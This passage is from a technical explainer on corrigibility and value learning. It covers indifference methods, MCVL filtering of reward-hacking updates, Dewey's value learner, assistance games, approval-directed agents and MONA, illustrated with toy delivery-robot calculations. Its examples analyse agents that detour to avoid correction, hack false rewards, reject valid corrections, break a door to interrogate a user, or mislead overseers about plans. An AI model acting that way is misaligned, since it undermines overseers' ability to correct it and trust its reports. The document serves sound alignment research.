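where e is the evidence so far, the first sum runs over possible worlds w, and the second runs over candidate utility functions u. The naive agent replaces P(u is correct | w) with P(u is correct | e, a), the probability it can assign before it hears the answer. With the original term back in place, a cake in a world where the agent has heard "cake" scores 1, and three deaths in a world where it has heard "death" score 3. Asking is then worth 2 on average, compared with 1.5 for not asking.

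The corrected formula can still fail if the agent learns badly. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", but its values will stay at 50/50 unless it asks. If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1, but if it doesn't, it will cause three deaths, which it scores at 1.5 under its 50/50 values. It therefore avoids asking, even though it already knows the answer. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause only one death, it would give up some utility to ask.

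Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever action the agent takes, the expected later probability that a utility function is correct must equal its present probability. Bayesian beliefs about facts already follow this rule, and a learning process that breaks it is riggable. The delivery robot satisfies the rule, and it avoids the user only because it scores the outcomes with fixed weights. A value learner therefore needs to follow the rule and also avoid scoring outcomes with fixed weights.

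Armstrong then found that this condition was too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. Without moral advice, it makes three of the easy thing and expects to score 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source is ready to tell it that the hard thing is the right one. If the agent listens, it will make one of the hard thing and score 1, so it avoids the source. Yet its probability that cakes are right still averages 50%, whether it listens or not.

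The stronger condition requires the same rule to hold given any fact. If deaths are easy, for example, the agent's probability that deaths are right must be the same whether or not it listens. The agent knows that listening would reduce that probability to zero, so the probability must already be zero, and the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant. Armstrong did not know how to design an agent that met this condition and suspected it might be too strong to be useful.

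### Paying the agent not to mind

He did have a cruder design that he could specify completely, which grew out of his 2010 proposal for making an AI indifferent to its off button. The shutdown signal passes through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The designer changes the agent's utility function so that each world where the signal gets through is worth the same as the matching world where it doesn't. The agent then gains nothing by disabling the button, and the designer doesn't have to give it the false belief that the button will never be pressed.

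Armstrong extended the idea to changes of values. When the agent switches from utility function u to utility function v, its overall utility becomes

U = v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the switch is blocked) + C,

where C is a constant left over from earlier switches. The formula takes away whatever the agent expects to gain under v and gives it what it would have expected if it had kept u. On average, the switch leaves it no better or worse off.

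Suppose the best-guess delivery robot uses this formula. If the user redirects it to the office, it expects to earn 1 under its new function. The formula subtracts that 1 and adds the 1 the robot would have expected from carrying on home. Passing the user therefore scores 1 whatever the user says, while the detour scores 0.95, so the robot takes the direct route and follows any correction.

Armstrong proved that an agent of this kind maximises u until the switch and v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking the switch or bringing it about. His method is in effect another way to get the behaviour of a TI-ignoring agent. His agent knows that the change is coming, but the compensation makes it plan as though the change won't happen, so, like the TI-ignoring robot, it wouldn't make a special trip to the park to ask the user anything.

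The robot would also throw away things it might soon need. On its way home, it would discard its office building pass to save a second, despite a 40% chance of needing the pass a few minutes later. Armstrong acknowledges his agent would sacrifice anything it might value in the future for a tiny gain now, and says indifference requires this. The agent also has no motive to maintain the machinery that updates it, and it might build other agents that lack such machinery.

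*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) later distinguished this kind of seamless transition from two other uses of indifference. One makes an agent act as though some event could never happen. The other makes rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to change the event's probability.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive form of compensation, in which an agent that shuts down receives the reward it expects once it has reached the button. The agent may still have a reason to steer around the button, because it might expect more reward from never going there. The paper suggests setting the compensation to the reward the agent would expect from avoiding shutdown altogether.

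*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) goes beyond indifference by giving the agent a slight preference for accepting updates. Each action comes in two forms, one that accepts updates and one that rejects them. The method gives both forms the long-run value of the rejecting one, then adds a small bonus for accepting. Because the agent could reject updates just by choosing the rejecting form, it has no reason to use resources to prevent them, and the bonus makes accepting the better choice.

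### Rejecting bad updates on purpose

An agent should resist some updates. A reinforcement learner can find a way to get more observed reward while doing worse on the true objective, which is known as reward hacking. Opryshko and colleagues try to prevent this with Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), in which an agent uses its current estimate of the goal to judge each new experience before learning from it.

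The agent has a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and a value function Q, which estimates the total reward from a given point onwards. To score a path, it adds up the predicted rewards for n steps and uses Q for everything after that:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

Here R is the reward model, not the true reward. Each new experience records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The agent handles it as follows:

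1. If the reward is close to the model's prediction, the agent stores the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of its networks and trains them for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It simulates both of the resulting policies from the same starting states, and scores them with its present reward model and value function, which it freezes for the comparison.
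4. It stores the experience if the policy trained with it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

The agent then trains on its stored experiences, and this training also updates the reward model. The agent's estimate of the goal can therefore change, but only through experiences that passed the filter.

The filter needed the long forecast. When Opryshko and colleagues compared policies only one training step apart, it didn't reliably prevent hacking. The policy changes only when the value function starts to rate the new behaviour higher, and by then the reward model also scores it highly. Replacing a bad experience with a large punishment also worked less well than discarding it. The punishments accumulated in memory and kept the forecast policies from learning the hack, so the filter became worse at detecting it.

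### The guarantees

Suppose that the agent's score for each forecast policy is within ε of that policy's expected reward under the true objective. Opryshko and colleagues prove three things about the filter:

- It rejects any experience that would lower the true expected reward by more than 2ε, compared with leaving it out.
- It never rejects an experience that would raise the true expected reward by more than 2ε.
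- Any experience it accepts lowers the true expected reward by at most 2ε.

The factor of two allows for the worst case, in which the agent overrates one policy by ε and underrates the other by ε. In practice, the same estimator scores both policies from the same starting states, so many of its errors should cancel.

If the agent simulates the world perfectly and runs enough simulations, ε is at most

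(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × (largest reward-model error) + γⁿ × (largest value-function error).

The standard gridworld settings use γ = 0.95 and n = 30. With these settings, a reward-model error of 0.01 at every step can add about 0.16 to ε, while the value function's error is scaled down to about a fifth of its size. The guarantees apply to one decision at a time, so small losses could still add up to a large one over many decisions.

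### Seven tasks with a false reward

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds and on three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each task offers some reward that is unrelated to the true objective or works against it.

| Task | True objective | Source of false reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A cell that pays +5, which the agent can exploit while moving the box down |
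| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell | The penalty for crossing disappears when the supervisor is away |
| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket that makes everything look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Collect diamonds | A switch that makes rocks pay +10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | A hidden button that pays +50 if the arm stays in one small area |
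| Ant | Walk forwards | Hard impacts at speed, which inflate the sensor reading |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards | Running fast with the front tip close to the ground |

They compared MCVL with the same learning algorithm without the filter, an "oracle" trained on the true reward, and a policy frozen after its initial training. The unfiltered learners exploited the false rewards. MCVL's final results, averaged over ten runs, were comparable to the oracle's in all seven tasks, and it learned faster than the oracle in three of the gridworlds. The frozen policy did much worse on the robot tasks, so MCVL didn't succeed there simply by not learning. In a version of Box Moving where collecting the +5 didn't interfere with moving the box up, MCVL accepted every experience.

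The agent had help in some of these tests. In Tomato Watering, it avoided the bucket only when the researchers gave it a model of the world that tracked the real tomatoes. In most of the experiments, it ran its simulations in the true environment instead of a learned model. The researchers tried a learned model only in Box Moving, where it worked just as well.

The filter also wasn't always necessary. A simpler agent, with no filter and a reward model frozen after the initial training, learned from everything and matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks. But in Absent Supervisor, nine of its ten runs did worse than the oracle's worst run, while MCVL kept up with the oracle. The simpler agent also exploited the bucket in Tomato Watering, although that comparison is unfair because only MCVL had the accurate model of the world. The filter seems to be most useful where the initial reward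 model contains errors that an agent could learn to exploit.

A common alternative is to penalise an agent for departing too far from a policy already known to be safe. Opryshko and colleagues checked whether any penalty strength would rank the oracle's policy above both the frozen policy and the hacking one. In Rocks and Diamonds, none did in any run. In Absent Supervisor, a suitable strength existed in every run with one method of deriving the policies, but in only 40% or 50% of runs with another. A penalty strong enough to prevent hacking often also prevented the desired improvements.

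MCVL takes a lot of computation. With the standard gridworld settings, checking one experience takes 10,000 training updates and 1,200 simulated steps. Skipping the check when the reward is unsurprising saves much of this, but training still took 1.8 times as long for Reacher, 3 times as long for Ant and 4.2 times as long for HalfCheetah.

### A veto on the right correction

A filter that judges updates by the current estimate can also reject an update that would correct the estimate. Suppose the best-guess delivery robot used such a filter and the user told it to go to the office. The robot would predict an office delivery if it learned from this instruction and a home delivery if it didn't. Under its current estimate, the office delivery scores 0 and the home delivery scores 1, so it would reject the update. If it weighted the scores by probability, they would be 0.4 and 0.6, and it would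 still reject the update.

In the original version of rocks and diamonds, the agent starts with a faulty reward function and the user corrects it. In the version that Opryshko and colleagues use, the agent starts with a good estimate and the switch would corrupt it. In both cases, the new information contradicts the agent's current estimate and would lead to behaviour that scores worse under it. A filter based only on these two facts cannot distinguish the user's correction from the switch's corruption.

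The guarantees don't help here, because they depend on the estimate being accurate. If the robot scores home at 1 and the office at 0 when the truth is the other way round, ε is 1. The filter's acceptance is then guaranteed only for corrections that would gain more than 2, and no correction can gain more than 1.

MCVL relies on seed data to start with a good estimate, so the agent first trains on experiences that contain no hacking, before it encounters any false rewards. For the gridworlds, this data came from safe versions with the source of false reward removed. For the robots, it came from random movements, which are very unlikely to trigger the false rewards. In Box Moving, just 300 steps of this training were enough to prevent hacking in every run, even though most runs hadn't yet found the best policy in the safe version. With no initial training, MCVL did no better than the unfiltered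 learner.

The seed data use the observed reward only in situations where it agrees with the true objective, so someone has to know in advance where the reward is trustworthy. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated starting estimate can entrench bad preferences. In their example, an agent in a boat-racing game learns to keep collecting boosts instead of following the course. If the reward model has already learned that boosts are good, the filter won't reject policies that exploit them.

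Good initial behavior may not last when the surroundings change. Increasing the number of supervisors shown in the Absent Supervisor environment from one to ten made the filter less consistent, although the change was purely visual. The reward model's predictions had become inaccurate in the unfamiliar scene.

None of the seven tasks checks whether a user could correct an agent that starts out confident in the wrong goal. A designer could let the user's explicit corrections bypass the filter, but would then have to protect that bypass from the agent and from anyone impersonating the user.

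## How can an agent foresee its updates without wanting to stop them?

The robot that detoured around the restaurant predicted the future correctly, but it scored the office delivery using an estimate it would have abandoned by then. Christiano's essay on Arbital describes two ways to fix this. A designer can give the agent a fixed goal that it doesn't fully know, so that feedback becomes evidence about the goal. Alternatively, the agent can learn what the user thinks of its conduct, including what the user would think of a robot that dodges corrections. Christiano considers both approaches viable and at least one of them necessary, and he was most interested in how different they seem.

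### A fixed goal that the agent doesn't know

Dewey's value learner, from *Learning What to Value*, has a fixed but unknown goal. At each step, it chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(h | e, a) × Σ U(h) × P(U | h)

Here e is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and h is a complete history, from the agent's first moment to its last. The outer sum covers every complete history that could still happen, and P(h | e, a) is the probability of h if the agent takes action a now. The inner sum covers the candidate utility functions. U(h) is the score that candidate U gives to the history, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right candidate, given everything that happens in h.

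The decisive term is P(U | h), because h includes conversations that haven't happened yet. When the agent considers a future in which the user says "office", it scores the delivery in that future with the beliefs it would have after hearing the word. If a programmer replaces P(U | h) with P(U | e), which conditions only on past observations, the agent scores every future with the beliefs it has today. Christiano points out that this is the naive procedure that led to the detour.

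The original delivery example, with its 60/40 split and its penalty of 0.05 for the detour, shows how much depends on this one term.

| History | Probability | Score using P(U \| h) | Score using P(U \| e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route, user silent, home delivery | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Direct route, user objects, office delivery | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Detour, home delivery | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With Dewey's weights, the direct route is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.0, so the robot goes past the restaurant. With the weights fixed at today's values, the same route is worth 0.52, and the robot takes the detour. No evidence arrives on the detour, so both ways of scoring give it the same value.

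Dewey's robot will also make the trip to the park, which the TI-ignoring robot refused to make, because knowing the address is worth 0.4 to it and the trip carries a penalty of only 0.05. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of comparison to language-model assistants, which ask a question only when the answer is worth more than the trouble of asking.

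Strictly speaking, the goal of Dewey's agent doesn't change. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* explains that a utility function that changes with the history is still a function of the history. The inner sum gives one number for each complete history, and the designer fixes all those numbers before the agent's first action, so when the user says "office", the robot finds out which history it is in.

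Omohundro's argument about goal preservation therefore still applies to this agent, but it gives the agent reason to protect the whole rule that connects evidence to scores. The agent would resist someone who tried to stop it listening to its user, because it expects to score better by listening. For the same reason, it might resist a designer who tried to fix a fault in the rule.

Armstrong criticises one detail of Dewey's version, its failure to distinguish between worlds that look the same to the agent. His own formula sums over worlds instead of histories. In the delivery example, the two formulas give the same average. On the detour, a home delivery is worth 1 in the 60% of worlds where home is right and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.6 before the penalty, as with Dewey's formula.

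### Certain to change, but not in a known direction

The proof that a Bayesian agent's possible later estimates average out to its present one takes two lines. Suppose the user will either object (o) or not (not-o). The robot's expected later probability for "home" is

P(home | o) × P(o) + P(home | not-o) × P(not-o)
= P(home and o) + P(home and not-o) = P(home).

The proof assumes that the probability the robot will assign to "home" after hearing an objection equals the probability it already assigns to "home" given that it hears one. So the robot has to forecast its learning with the same rule it will use to learn. Armstrong notes the close link to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle (1984), which holds roughly that an agent that knows its later probabilities should have them now.

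The identity also holds for unreliable evidence. Suppose the user is distracted and notices a passing robot only half the time. If the item belongs at the office, the user objects with probability 0.5, so the chance of an objection is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. After an objection, the robot's probability for "home" is 0. After silence, it is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The average is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, the same as before. The direct route is now worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, which is less than with an attentive user but still well above the 0.55 for the detour.

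This identity does not by itself stop an agent from avoiding feedback, as the example of the averaging robot showed. It rules out only actions that the agent expects to shift its estimate towards an easier goal. Dewey remarked that an agent with a well-behaved probability distribution can't deliberately raise the probability of one of its candidate goals.

If an agent scores the future with its later beliefs, and also meets Armstrong's stronger condition that its actions can't shift its expected values given any fact, it will never avoid learning that requires no sacrifice. It won't seek learning for its own sake either. It asks about values for the same reason it asks about traffic, to make better decisions, and it wouldn't care what it learned if it couldn't affect the world.

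A designer might want an agent to be more eager to learn its values, at least when it is new and knows very little. Armstrong warned that adding a reward for knowing its values would break the symmetry and inevitably give the agent a reason to avoid some updates. For instance, it might avoid a person it expected to contradict its earlier teachers, because the conversation would make it "unlearn" some of its values. He still thought a designer could estimate the effect of such a reward precisely if the agent otherwise met his conditions.

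### What a direct learning agent wants from its user

Everitt and colleagues state the same repair in causal terms. Their direct learning agent replaces the series of reward functions θₜ, at least conceptually, with one fixed θ\* that it never observes. It also receives a stream of data from the user that may contain information about θ\*. The agent can't tamper with θ\*, because its actions have no effect on θ\*. But it can influence the data, if only by choosing a route that passes the user, so the remaining question is what sort of influence it would want to have.

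Their Claim 4 is that a direct learning agent's only instrumental goal concerning the data is to make them more informative about θ\*. The claim rests on three assumptions, adapted from those behind Claims 2 and 3: the data don't directly affect the state of the world, they carry no information about how the world works, and the reward doesn't depend on them directly. Under these assumptions, the data can raise the agent's reward only by changing what the agent does, and the agent can learn from them only about θ\*.

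In the gridworld of rocks and diamonds, a direct learning agent that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user's tile as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. A TI-considering agent avoids that tile, and a TI-ignoring agent crosses it only if it is on the way. If the gridworld also contained an untrustworthy source of data, the direct learning agent would not update on it.

However, Claim 4 puts no limit on how the agent makes the data more informative. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Suppose the delivery robot's user is in a meeting behind a locked door. Both of the robot's candidate reward functions depend only on where the item ends up and the penalty for travel, so neither penalises breaking down the door. Doing so and demanding an answer is therefore worth up to 0.4 to the robot. A designer could add candidates that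 penalise broken doors and frightened users, but would have to anticipate those harms.

The agent can also misread the data. Its conclusions depend heavily on its prior over θ\* and on its likelihood function, which gives the probability of each response from the user under each candidate. The designer has to supply this function because the agent never observes θ\* or the true reward, so it can't check the function against experience. Suppose the designer assumed that users shout at passing robots at random. A shout would then be equally likely whichever address was right. Even with no incentive to avoid the user or resist correction, the robot would keep its belief at 60/40 and carry on to the house while the user protested.

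A common likelihood assumes that the user acts more or less rationally to achieve the intended task, and is more likely to take better actions. Everitt and colleagues point out that this likelihood doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with, since a corrupted instruction need not look like anyone's rational choice.

### Two players with one reward function

So far, the user has been a source of data. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a second player who also plans ahead. An assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, consists of:

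- a set S of world states, with a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state given the present state and both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters and a shared reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ);
- a probability distribution P₀ over the initial state and θ, and a discount factor γ for later rewards.

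The game begins with a random draw of the initial state and θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players act, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies has the highest expected total reward, averaged over the possible values of θ.

Like Dewey's agent, this robot has a fixed objective. It always tries to maximise the human's reward, and gets better at doing so as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person who wants coffee in the morning. The robot should learn that the person wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself.

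Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without an added bonus for either. Good teaching can differ from good performance. In an example from the paper, a human makes office supplies first, and then a robot does. The human can make two items in total. The robot can make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of just one. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and only the human knows θ.

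Suppose θ is 0.47, so staples are slightly better. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.06. If the robot starts with every value of θ equally likely and assumes that the human is simply doing the best job possible, it will conclude from the two staples that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It will then make 90 staples, worth 47.7, for a total of 48.76. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot will infer that the two are equally valuable and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. The human gives up 0.06 to show that the preference is weak, and the total rises by more than 2. Making one of each is better whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

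Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The robot can therefore discard its record of the human's past actions as long as it keeps the belief it formed from them.

How the robot reads the human's actions can decide whether the human is able to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, studied a game in which a human and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the shape the human wants requires the next block to go on the side. The other shape needs one block on the side and one on top, in either order. A naive robot, which assumes that the human is acting as if alone, expects a side block with certainty if the human wants the first shape and half the time if the human wants the other. If its prior for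 the wanted shape is b, then after a side block its belief is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.25, this comes to 0.4, so the robot still thinks the other shape is more likely and finishes it. Putting the block on top would be worse, because it would strengthen the robot's mistaken belief. Whenever b is below a third, the human can't do anything at that point to stop the robot from building the wrong shape.

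Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead propose a robot that assumes the human chooses actions partly for what they convey. A human who wanted the other shape would do better to put the block on top, since that would leave no doubt. The robot therefore infers from a side block that the human wants the first shape. In the class of games they analysed, a robot that reasons this way identifies the goal in one step, whatever it believed beforehand. Earlier researchers had worried that such a robot would go wrong with people who weren't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it at least responds more strongly to what people do, and so leaves them more control.

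All of these models assume that there is a fixed θ to learn. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting the human's preference change between rounds. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values can't be measured on a common scale. An assistance game represents uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but assumes the person has one. If Berlin is right, there may be no true function to learn. This could matter a great deal for an agent asked to weigh liberty against equality, though it hardly matters for one learning a delivery address.

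### Learning what the user thinks of the method

Christiano's other repair doesn't need a true utility function. If someone asked the user whether the robot should avoid the restaurant to escape correction, the user would obviously say no. The robot can learn that answer the same way it learns where the user wants a parcel. Christiano acknowledges that such a robot isn't learning human values in the strict sense, because people have no fundamental interest in how a robot makes its decisions. He compares what it learns to robust instructions.

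An approval-directed agent is built entirely on this idea. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* introduces it with an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after, for example, a few hours of thought, perhaps with help from assistants and powerful computers. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In practice, Hugh doesn't usually rate any actions.

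Such an agent seeks information if its overseer would want it to, so its behavior depends on how the overseer rates actions. In Christiano's example, the agent, Arthur, thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that his overseer, Hugh, knows for sure whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur will drive across, because crossing is very probably the best action and a disastrous crossing scores no worse than an unnecessary delay.

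The same rating scheme would stop the delivery robot from asking questions. Suppose the user is in the park and rates the robot's options knowing the right address. Going straight home has an expected rating of 0.6, going straight to the office 0.4, and visiting the park 0, because asking for the address is never the best option to someone who already knows it. So the robot goes home without asking. If the user instead rates each option by how well it would turn out, visiting the park gets 0.95 whichever address is right. Going home still has an expected rating of 0.6, so the robot goes to the park.

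Christiano recommends this second way of rating, along with marking down risks that were unreasonable given what Arthur knew. He also suggests that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes require Arthur to consult him in person, even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Arthur would then also ask when he only thinks he knows. This partly protects against the kind of error that left the direct learning robot unable to understand shouting, although Arthur still has to predict correctly that Hugh would want to be consulted.

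### Why approval suits an agent with limited computing power

Dewey's formula requires scoring every complete history, which no real agent can do. If an agent cuts the calculation short, it can regain the motive to interfere with its later selves. The post *value learners and wireheading* explains that an agent that looks only N steps ahead has a reason to rewrite itself to look N − 1 steps ahead at the next step, then N − 2, and so on. Otherwise, its later selves will start to care about things beyond the end of its present plan.

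A commenter there illustrates this with a hedonist who cares only about the next three years. The hedonist plans to take out a loan due in three years and spend the money on pleasure. But in two years, the hedonist will be thinking about the three years after that, and will be too worried about the debt to enjoy life. The best plan by the hedonist's present standard is to take the loan and also find some way not to worry about it later. Similarly, a Go program that searches a limited number of moves ahead may make a worse move now to limit its own later choices, because it will evaluate the board differently by then.

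An approval-directed agent can avoid planning that far ahead. It needs to predict how an overseer would rate the actions available now, and if its predictions are rough, its behaviour will be roughly what the overseer wanted. Christiano says this approach is very easy to adapt to agents with limited memory and approximate inference. He also expects it to fail gracefully. If the overseer were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, the agent would do careless work, but wouldn't relentlessly pursue a distorted version of the overseer's values.

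Approval-direction also makes the learning rule easier to repair. Whether Arthur stays approval-directed, or keeps the same overseer, depends on what Hugh would approve of. If Hugh wants to change how Arthur learns, Arthur has no separate goal that the change would frustrate. Dewey's agent, by contrast, would use its old learning rule to judge the new one.

Christiano admits that approval seems less principled than a fixed unknown goal. An agent with a fixed goal judges all its decisions by a single standard and values moral information exactly as it values any other information. But its designer must work within a Bayesian framework and decide how the agent should combine conflicting preferences. With approval, the standard is whatever the overseer would say. This limits the agent's performance, because it will take an action only if the action looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. In chess,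 it would play the moves that Hugh would think are good, which may not be the best ones.

Goal-directed behaviour might also return through the way Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings. He has to decide what to calculate and what to look up, and he might make those choices in pursuit of accurate predictions. Christiano's answer is to make these internal decisions approval-directed as well, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. Christiano thought the most important open question about the proposal was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way, without goal-directed behaviour inside it.

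### Training on approval

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), traces approval feedback to Christiano's work in 2014. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for everything that follows from it. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) rewards an action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later:

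reward for this action = immediate reward + approval

The overseer supplies the foresight, so the agent can learn long plans, but only ones that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that, under this objective, an agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the present step. So the agent has no reason to protect its goal from a later correction, unless the overseer would approve of it doing so.

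In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers rewarded the tests for being correct but not for thoroughness. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward and wrote much better programs. The overseer didn't need to recognise the trick, since trivial tests don't look very useful.

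The benefit requires that approval not depend on what actually happens after an action. When Farquhar and colleagues let it depend on outcomes, tricks that took several steps could return. Even when approval ignores outcomes, the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, for example by making a bad plan sound good. The agent also won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't understand, which is why the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. Likewise, if an agent trained only on approval sees that an odd question would reveal a great deal about what its user wants, it has no incentive to ask unless the overseer can also see why the question is useful.

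## When is further learning about values worth having, by the agent's present lights?

The direct learning robot goes to the park because it expects to deliver better once it knows the address. Its reasoning follows a general theorem. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never expects to do worse by looking at free information before choosing. According to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, L. J. Savage had proved a form of the theorem in 1954, and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s, in a manuscript later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990).

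The theorem is about learning facts, such as an address. Whether it also covers learning what is worth wanting depends on how far the agent trusts its future opinions.

### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent has to choose one of several actions, and can first find out which of several possible answers, e, is the true one. Let EU(a | e) be the expected score of action a if the answer is e. An agent that chooses now has to use the same action for every answer, so the best it can expect is

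max over a of [ Σ P(e) × EU(a | e) ].

An agent that looks first can choose a different action for each answer, so it expects

Σ P(e) × [ max over a of EU(a | e) ].

The expected value of looking before acting can't be lower than that of acting now. Whatever action was best before looking is still available afterwards, so for each answer the informed agent does at least as well as it would have done with that action. The two values are equal only if a single action is best whatever the answer. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to setting taxes. A government that can set a different tax rate in each of fifty states can't do worse than with one national rate, because it could choose the national rate in every state.

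The proof relies on several conditions, and philosophers have found a counterexample for each.

- **Looking is free and spoils nothing.** Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Reading a plot summary first would reveal the villain and ruin the novel.
- **The agent will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action.** Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to implant a "mindworm", which will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows.
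- **The facts that matter don't depend on the agent's choices, and looking tells the agent only the answer.** Skyrms points out that the theorem fails in Jeffrey's decision theory, which judges an action partly by what it is a sign of. Such an agent may refuse a free look because looking would itself be bad news.
- **The possible pieces of evidence don't overlap.** Ahmed and Salow's counterexample is a clock with no markings.

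Suppose a clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, and an observer who glances at it can locate the hand only to within one place on either side. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the observer wrongly concludes that the number is probably even. The observer makes the same kind of mistake wherever the hand points. Anyone offered bets on odd or even, each costing 60 cents and paying $1, should therefore decide without looking, because looking always makes the losing bet seem better.

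This works only if the observer can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. An observer who knew that the glance had left 52, 53 and 54 as the possible positions could work out that the hand was at 53. Philosophers disagree about whether perception can leave someone unsure what their evidence is. A robot could avoid the problem by updating on the reading in its sensor log, since each log entry is a single definite reading.

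The theorem also requires the agent to judge its later choices by the standard it will use to make them, since both formulas use the same EU. This condition matters most for a value learner. A direct learning robot meets it, so the theorem applies to the user's answer just as it would to a traffic report. A TI-considering robot doesn't, so listening to the user can leave it worse off by its own scoring, even when the user is always right.

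### A user who is often wrong

Suppose the user in the park gives the right address with probability q, whichever address is right. Let q be at least one half, and suppose the visit carries no penalty. The robot starts at 60/40 in favour of home. If it hears "office", Bayes' rule makes the office more likely than home only if

0.4 × q > 0.6 × (1 − q),

which means that q has to be more than 0.6. Below that, the robot goes home whatever the user says, and it is right 60% of the time. Above it, the robot follows the answer and is right with probability q. The answer is therefore worth q − 0.6 if q is more than 0.6, and nothing otherwise.

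*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the corresponding result for even odds, where a signal that is correct with probability q is worth q − 1/2. An agent with no opinion benefits from any source that is right more than half the time, but an agent that already leans one way needs a source more reliable than its own opinion.

A robot that weighs advice correctly can't expect to lose by hearing it, even if the advice is unreliable. Ahmed and Salow make the same point about a racing tip. A bettor who has some view of how reliable the tipster is can't expect to lose by listening, because the bettor can always ignore the tip. But this is no longer guaranteed if the robot knows that it will handle the answer badly. The table shows the expected true reward from asking for three ways of treating the answer. A robot that doesn't ask gets 0.6.

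| What the robot will do with the answer | User right 55% of the time | User right 80% of the time | User always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh it by Bayes' rule | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Obey it | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Do the opposite, as with a mindworm | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

If the user is right 55% of the time, a robot that will obey the answer loses 0.05 by asking, so it should accept any penalty below 0.05 to avoid the user. Avoiding the user increases the expected true reward here, unlike the TI-considering robot's detour. Ahmed and Salow credit Geanakoplos (1989) with a general account of such failures, which arise when agents take signals at face value, forget things or indulge in wishful thinking.

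This is awkward for a designer who wants a robot to obey every instruction so that people can always correct it. A robot that can foresee its own obedience and is trying to serve the true objective has good reason to avoid anyone it considers less reliable than its own estimate.

The value of an answer also depends on what other answers the robot will get. Asking one or two users who are each right 55% of the time is worth nothing to a robot that weighs the answers correctly, because even if both say "office", the probability of home is still 50.1%. But if three independent users of this kind all say "office", the probability of home falls to about 45%, and the robot changes course. Asking all three is worth about 0.012. If the robot instead starts at even odds, the first answer is worth something, but a second of the same quality adds nothing. The second answer either agrees with the first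 or returns the robot to even odds, and in neither case does the robot gain by changing its choice.

### When a change of belief is learning

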